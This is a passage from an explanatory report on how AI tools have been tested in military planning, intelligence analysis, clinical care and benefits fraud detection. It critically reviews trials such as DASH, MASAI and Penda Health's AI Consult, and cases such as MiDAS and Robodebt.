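A pass would also mean less for software than it does for a person. The exam left out radio speech, and the researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. A human trainee who passes can probably understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cockpit, even if no exercise included such a report, but examiners can't assume the same of Hawk. Passing would qualify Hawk for harder tests, much as trainees go on to further training before they handle real traffic.

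### Battle plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force tests planning software in two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, built tools for them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people.

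Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the programme, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said an algorithm produced ten plans in about 8 seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's plans were viable. For example, a tool might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud cover.

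Published figures for the number of options differ. The department reported 30 times more options than crews produced alone, while Claude's figures imply just over three times as many. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary of a DASH experiment also gives a figure of three times. The sources may have counted different things.

More plans are useful only if someone can sort them. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. The department says one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, 300 plans would include 90 invalid ones, and a commander in a hurry couldn't read all 300. The department adds that a single adjustment would have raised the tool's figure above 90 per cent, but the developers would need to test that prediction on problems they hadn't already seen.

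DASH 3, in September 2025, used a wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. The participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, gives these results:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
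| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The Air Force ran the experiment, evaluated the plans and published the figures. Henley doesn't identify the scorers or give the number of plans, so outsiders can't tell how precise the percentages are.

Comparing people with the best of several tools also favours the software. Suppose six tools each produce valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and testers score 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores will average about 89 per cent through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but the Air Force should retest the winning tool on new problems before relying on its score.

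Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, a one-hour limit and a lot of pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The human participants used unclassified approximations of their usual systems. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool converted all of it into a form its software could read. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

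The comparison still has some value under these conditions, because real wars produce unfamiliar problems and staff may need software most when they have too much to read. But the result applies to stressed people working outside their specialism, and experienced planners on routine tasks might do much better than 48 per cent.

The speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. Producing possible plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If the whole process took two hours, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one would save 15 per cent of the time.

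DASH 3 didn't fully test the weather problem that Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. This is a reasonable way to add a surprise, but it doesn't show whether a tool would detect the cloud in a live weather report.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round in which veteran operators wrote the scenarios and the rules of engagement changed during the mission. The organisers compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but the article doesn't report how good the plans were. The most useful figure would be how often crews using the tools made good final decisions, since the Air Force intends people to keep making those decisions.

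### Directive 203 and how to test it

Experts can check a battle plan against fuel limits and weapon ranges, but they may have nothing as definite to check an intelligence report against. US intelligence agencies therefore also assess how analysts reach and express their conclusions. The standards for this are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015, since amended). Each agency must regularly review its reports against them.

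The directive contains nine standards of analytic technique. Simulated missions can test the three below particularly well, because the designers control the evidence.

| Standard | What the report must do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, including possible deception | Supply ten articles that all repeat one official's claim, and see whether the report treats them as one source |
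| Uncertainty | State how likely a judgement is and explain the doubts | Remove an important document, and see whether the stated uncertainty changes |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and identify what would make them more or less likely | Write evidence that fits two explanations, then add a report that fits only one |

For sourcing, the directive relies on another directive, *Sourcing Requirements*, which encourages analysts to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 also covers how to cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

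Directive 203 assigns fixed probability ranges to ordinary words for uncertainty. A "roughly even chance" means a probability of 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. It also defines matching terms for lower probabilities.

Scorers can't call a "likely" judgement wrong just because the event didn't happen. They have to collect many such judgements and check whether 55 to 80 per cent of the events happened. Ten judgements would be too few, because even if each event had a 65 per cent chance, there would be about a one in ten chance that four or fewer happened.

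Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive doesn't define levels of confidence, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has worked on thousands of assessments says very few used the directive's probability framework. If that experience is typical, a language model trained on old reports would learn habits that don't meet the official standard.

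ODNI's AI directive for the intelligence agencies, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, leaves analytic bias to Directive 203, which ODNI wrote for human analysts. There is no settled way to verify that a language model complies with Directive 203, and Air Force intelligence staff pose how to do so as a research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

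Automatic scoring is a poor substitute for expert readers. Common measures of summary quality count the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a summary that drops "not" from "the aircraft did not carry gas" can still score well despite reversing the meaning. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) also identified pitfalls in such measures for intelligence work.

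Designers can base a mission on a past case or an invented one. A past case has realistic evidence, and scorers may know the outcome. But the outcome may also be in a language model's training data, so the model can appear to reason well from the documents when it is recalling the answer. An invented case avoids this problem and lets the designers plant a deceptive source. However, writers tend to include details because they matter to the case, while most details in real files are irrelevant. An agency would benefit from using both kinds.

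### Trials with analysts

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative public trial. German soldiers were recruited from a master's course in intelligence, and some of them, chosen at random, were given an AI tool. The soldiers had to brief a commander on the poison gas attack that killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017.

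All participants had the same 50 news articles from several countries. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and a third were distractions. Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing a source for each answer, and 5 minutes to judge how likely various statements were. One group had an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The other group had an ordinary keyword search.

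Seven experienced analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours 49 minutes on average, and their answers served as the answer key. The 14 participants with AI averaged 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the 15 without it. The AI group's probability estimates were also slightly closer to the seven analysts' estimates.

The tool helped most with short factual questions, such as how many people had been injured. On three sets of questions that needed longer arguments, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit falls as questions become more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, but the AI group scored higher on average on those sets too, and a trial with 29 people could easily miss a real benefit. Two of the three sets also came near the end, when both groups were running out of time.

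The choice of distracting articles may have made the tool look better. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so the obvious keyword search returned all 50. Real archives also contain irrelevant matches, but an experienced analyst might choose better keywords than a student does in the first half hour.

The trial is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the key records what seven experts thought, and they could share a mistake. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the tool's answers, so the trial doesn't show whether participants would have caught them. In separate tests, the researchers noticed that some summary settings added too much information from the model's training data. In a trial based on a famous past event, the tool's answers could therefore include information from outside the 50 articles.

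The trial doesn't support the suggestion, also made by Nitzl and colleagues, that AI could save time. They compare the nearly four hours the experts took with the AI group's 30 minutes, but the researchers imposed the 30-minute limit on both groups, and the group without AI finished in the same time.

Other public studies are also small. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten military personnel with intelligence experience tested a tool that drafts situation reports. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found, in a study of 32 participants, that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones. This skill is directly relevant to the sourcing standard, since an opponent can plant a fake photograph.

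Agencies may have run larger trials in secret. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review published in July, notes that none of the published papers it covers measured whether people make better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence. Researchers could test this by giving officers reports written with and without AI on the same invented crisis, asking them to choose a response, and having experts who know the true situation score the choices.

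## Trials with clinicians and patients

AI tools are easier to judge in medicine than in intelligence analysis because somebody usually finds out what happened to the patient. Researchers can give a tool to some clinicians, withhold it from others and compare how their patients fare. But a bad tool could hurt those patients, so researchers normally test it in stages before running such a trial.

### From shadow mode to follow-up

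Shadow mode shows how often the tool would raise an alarm on current patients and whether it works with incomplete notes, but not whether anyone would act on the alarm. Next, a few clinicians use the tool under supervision, and someone checks its advice soon enough to stop its use if the advice is dangerous. A randomised trial then compares patients treated with and without the tool. Researchers follow them until the outcome is clear, which may take only two weeks for a chest infection but takes years for breast cancer.

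Clinicians who volunteer to try a new tool may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues or see patients who are easier to treat. Assigning the tool at random makes the groups with and without it similar on average, even in ways that researchers didn't think to measure.

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients needs the fewest people and works well for scans, because a department can send one patient's images through the AI and the next patient's through the usual process. It works badly for tools that give advice, because clinicians will apply what they learn from the tool to patients they treat without it. Randomising clinicians avoids this, but they can still pass on what they learn to colleagues in the other group. Randomising clinics largely avoids that too, but needs many more patients.

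The reason is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less information. The required number of patients rises by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and *ρ* measures how alike the results of patients who share a clinician are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients' results) to 1 (identical). A Kenyan trial described below was designed for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.006. Its 9,000 patients gave about as much information as 6,000 independent ones. If the researchers had randomised the 16 clinics rather than the clinicians, with the same *ρ*, the 9,000 patients would have given only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

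Many AI tools are meant to save time rather than improve care, and a hospital may be satisfied if patients do no worse. A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show this, because a small trial would rarely detect a real one. Researchers instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse by more than a set margin. If usual care misses 10 cancers per 1,000 people and the margin is 20 per cent, the trial has to rule out a rate above 12 per 1,000. Researchers set the margin by judging how much harm the time saved could justify. They do this before the trial because, if they had seen the results, they could choose a margin that the tool happened to meet.

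### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, and Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether software could replace the second reader for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to AI-supported or standard reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

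The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers did an interim safety check after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The false positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, the trial later showed a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The table combines the panel's detection rates with the final results.

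| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women then have treatment they don't need. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

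The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The margin allowed an increase of up to 20 per cent, a ratio of 1.20, which AI-supported reading narrowly met. The result doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, since it is also compatible with an 18 per cent increase. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If both groups had had 93, the top of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have missed its margin even with more than 100,000 women.

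Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain. But sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding harmless cancers also raises it. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent.

The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should provide better evidence. If the software caught dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the same women next time.

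For a programme short of radiologists, MASAI is already good evidence in favour of the software, because it showed a large saving in work with no sign of worse screening. The trial, funded by charities and public bodies, used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. It looks like an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and MASAI didn't test the new allocation.

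### An AI adviser in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers with three years' training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional warning and red for a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool.

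Penda first used a version that answered only when an officer asked. Its quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, though one case had too little documentation to assess. By the formula for error-free tests, 99 cases without harmful advice support a claim that the harm rate is below about 3 per cent. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a rate near 3 per cent would still mean about 30 pieces of harmful advice daily.

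In January 2025 Penda switched on a new version of the tool for a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the others it ran in shadow mode, recording warnings without showing them. During the first month, staff who sat in on consultations found that the tool often answered too slowly to be useful, a problem that testing before release had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The shadow-mode records also showed that officers who saw red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose warnings were hidden. Penda responded by coaching officers and telling each one how they compared with their peers.

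To measure errors, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which together give approximate error rates.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Approximate rate without the tool | Approximate rate with the tool |
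|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The improvements are large, but the doctors rated notes rather than patients. An officer who recorded the same care more fully would probably score better. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group didn't feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than four in ten patients gave an answer. The officers with the tool also received coaching on its warnings, so the study tested the tool and the coaching together.

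OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The doctors did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could bias the ratings, but the company still helped choose how to measure its own product. The researchers also had language models rate the visits, and the models' ratings showed a larger benefit than the doctors' ratings did. The reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent when rated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 13 per cent when rated by the doctors, so a developer that relied on automatic grading would have overstated its product's effect.

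In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) assessed care plans at two Nigerian clinics against a better reference than written notes. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after AI feedback. Doctors at the clinics examined and treated the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check.

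### What happened to the Kenyan patients

A later trial of Penda's tool measured patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Three of the 15 authors worked for Penda, and none listed OpenAI as an employer.

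The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported cases without knowing who had the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when one group has more patients at clinics where treatment fails often. Patients were spread unevenly, with one clinic contributing 329 to the AI group and 24 to the other. The tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

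The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1, which was a lot to expect from advice that officers could ignore. They would have needed more than 50,000 patients to detect a fall of one-fifth on the same assumptions. Independent reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, in a sample of 2,000 visits. Most primary care patients recover whatever the officer decides, so better decisions may make little difference within two weeks.

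Officers also often did not follow the advice fully. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5 per cent fully, 57.3 per cent partly and the rest not at all, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases. Penda had pushed officers to act on warnings in its first study, but this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

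The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If the earlier version had produced such warnings at the same rate, an audit of 99 cases would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of finding none. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel reviewed only red warnings from a newer version, but Penda's own staff may also have been more lenient than the panel.

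Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe because their reviewers linked no hospital admission or death to it. They also warn that the trial can't establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. The trial had no preset margin for harm, and only 31 patients in the analysis died or were admitted to hospital, 14 of them in the AI group. The confidence interval for that comparison includes nearly double the odds of harm with the tool. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an officer named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would have missed. Such cases show that the tool can help, but it would take a larger trial to find out whether they outnumber the cases in which it misleads clinicians.

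### When patients use the model themselves

At Penda, a trained officer decides what to do with the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how members of the public use such advice on their own. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

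Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. They then had a language model play the patient and consult each of them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
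| Real users with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and a layperson has little basis for choosing between them. Some advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

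Standard tests would not have revealed any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the answer right. A low exam score is a good reason to reject a model, but patients may still be unable to use one that scores well.

Testing with simulated patients was more realistic than an exam but still misleading. Simulated patients did better than real people, and a model's success with them in a scenario only weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right action. It didn't predict at all whether real people would name a relevant condition. The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

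Developers can use simulated people to find faults cheaply before they recruit real participants. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) expanded 276 clinical interviews into 480,000 simulated decisions by psychologists and found that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's assessment by 23 per cent. But the simulated psychologists followed rules that the researchers had written, so this result is a prediction that would need to be tested in a trial with real psychologists.

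The Oxford participants were only acting, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether users will benefit. In *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, Pye (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI product, failed to direct users to medical attention in more than half of emergency cases in its first independent evaluation. Because that was a different test, it doesn't show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. Rerunning the ten scenarios with new participants and current models would show whether it has.

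### How many devices have had such trials

Few AI devices on the American market have undergone a trial like MASAI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 |
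| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Evaluated for patient-centred outcomes | 3 |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy rather than patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness and quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of them, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. The count of 34 may be slightly too high, since the review's breakdown lists four of the trials as retrospective.

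The search probably also missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found them mainly through registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages, where trials run by academics may not appear. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software used in MASAI as FDA-approved, yet the review found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. The review also doesn't compare AI devices with those that don't use AI, many of which also reach the market through 510(k) clearance without a clinical trial. Even if ten times as many devices had a public trial of patient outcomes as the review found, 98 per cent would still lack one.

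### Does every device need an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a device is ready only when it has shown a lasting benefit to patients. They propose tests on varied recorded data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres.

The last requirement is too weak in some respects and too demanding in others. If MASAI had enrolled only 2,000 women, it would have included three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two methods. At Penda, where treatment failed for 2 per cent of patients, a trial of that size would have had a less than 50 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate. But a trial as large as MASAI for each of the 1,357 devices would need about 144 million participants, and many of the devices would have changed before their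 trials ended.

Some devices don't need a trial with clinicians and patients. If a program measures the volume of the heart and doctors already know how to act on that measurement, comparing its results with careful manual measurements should be enough. A new breast screening program also doesn't need its own trial of 100,000 women if it works the same way as a program that has passed one and performs as well on the same recorded images.

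An outcome trial is much easier to justify when a device changes who gets treated or replaces a check that a person used to make. The benefit of a sepsis alert or a chatbot for patients depends on how people respond. An accurate alert may help no one if nurses ignore it or doctors have already started treatment, and a chatbot that can produce the right answer may still fail to convey it.

Hospitals can also make such trials cheaper. A hospital that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can randomly choose which clinicians get it first, as Penda did, and use its routine records to compare the results. This wouldn't work for very rare harms, but it would give many hospitals better evidence than they have now.

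### The FDA's proposal to assess AI like a clinician

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that generate text, images or other content. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Comments are due by 19 October 2026.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper would set a device's risk on two scales. One is the activity it performs:

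- giving information without directing anyone
- directing a person's action
- acting under a clinician's supervision
- acting entirely by itself

The other scale is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A program that summarises a patient's history for a doctor would probably rank low on the first scale, and one that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank high on both. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), tools for patients may need stronger controls because laypeople are less able to recognise errors. The Oxford results support this. The law firm Crowell advises companies that a product they market as purely informational might still count as directing action.

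The device would then go through two kinds of assessment, loosely modelled on a doctor's exams and supervised practice. Benchmarking would test its knowledge, analysis and safety on reusable sets of cases. Clinical confirmation would test it in conditions closer to real use, and could include real patients' past records, shadow mode, standardised patient interactions, review by clinicians and prospective studies. The amount of evidence required would depend on the risk.

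Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, finds these methods reasonable but objects that they are essentially verification and validation under new names. The new names may confuse companies that already have to document both. Her more serious objection is that the paper doesn't explain how developers should write requirements for a device whose output varies. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and assessment. The FDA has not settled how many cases a test needs or which outcomes it should measure.

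She also doubts that the FDA would accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring. Its guidance already allows this trade for some devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

The comparison with doctors is also weak because a model repeats its blind spots in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spots affect her own patients, and colleagues with different training may notice them. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence about one widely used model than about any single doctor, especially at the clinical confirmation stage. If developers could satisfy that stage with simulated patients alone, a model like those in the Oxford study might pass without helping the people who consult it.

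## Pilots in benefits administration

Benefits offices use AI for three jobs. A chatbot may answer claimants' questions, where the main harm is that a wrong answer leads an eligible person to miss a deadline or never apply. A tool may help caseworkers decide eligibility, where the main harm is a wrongful denial. Software may also flag claims that look fraudulent or mistaken. If it flags an honest person's claim, she may wait for money while an official goes through her bank statements, or have to repay a debt she never owed.

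### What a fraud flag is worth

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2 per cent of the claims are fraudulent. A tool with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only about 14 per cent of the flagged claims are fraudulent, but that is seven times the rate an office would find by checking claims at random, so the tool helps it choose which claims to check first. If the office stopped payment on every flagged claim, it would cut off 980 honest claimants along with 160 fraudulent ones.

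The investigation therefore has to be far more accurate than the tool. If investigators confirm 95 per cent of the real frauds but also wrongly find fraud in 5 per cent of the honest claims flagged, they make 152 correct findings and 49 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the people they find guilty are innocent. To keep wrong findings below 1 per cent of all fraud findings, they would have to wrongly find fraud in fewer than about one in 640 of the honest claims flagged. That takes evidence about the particular claim, such as a payslip for the week in question and the claimant's own explanation, and payments should normally continue until investigators have obtained it.

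### MiDAS and Robodebt

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically. The agency was short of money after the recession and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It could spread a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March might seem to have hidden wages.

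Michigan later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the state had imposed large penalties automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

MiDAS has three published error rates. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives 93 per cent for findings that no human reviewed. For all of the roughly 50,000 fraud findings up to August 2015, the rate is at least 40 per cent, because the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 were false and was still reviewing others. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, which gives an error rate of 92 per cent. That figure probably overstates the error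 rate for all findings, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Many others couldn't appeal in time because the agency hadn't notified them properly.

State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agency's commitments to address these faults, including matching wages to particular weeks, sending fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delaying collection during an appeal. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

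Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's income over a year rather than a quarter. It compared the fortnightly income they had reported with the annual income on their tax returns, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have concealed that amount every fortnight for six months. Officials could have obtained her payslips before demanding money, but the scheme made her prove she owed nothing.

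The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020 with more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A public inquiry heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that the inquiry also found that senior officials who designed and ran the scheme knew it was unlawful. A timeline in The Conversation records that the government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million, with A$112 million in interest. A court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, and the first payments were due from October, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

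Both systems applied fixed rules that people had written, rather than a modern learned model. The software could pass verification by averaging the income correctly. Checking it against a few hundred old claims with weekly payslips would have exposed the fault, provided the sample included people with irregular work.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did far more testing. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

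The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. Its designers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and they left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that they trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

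It then had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports applied four measures to the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

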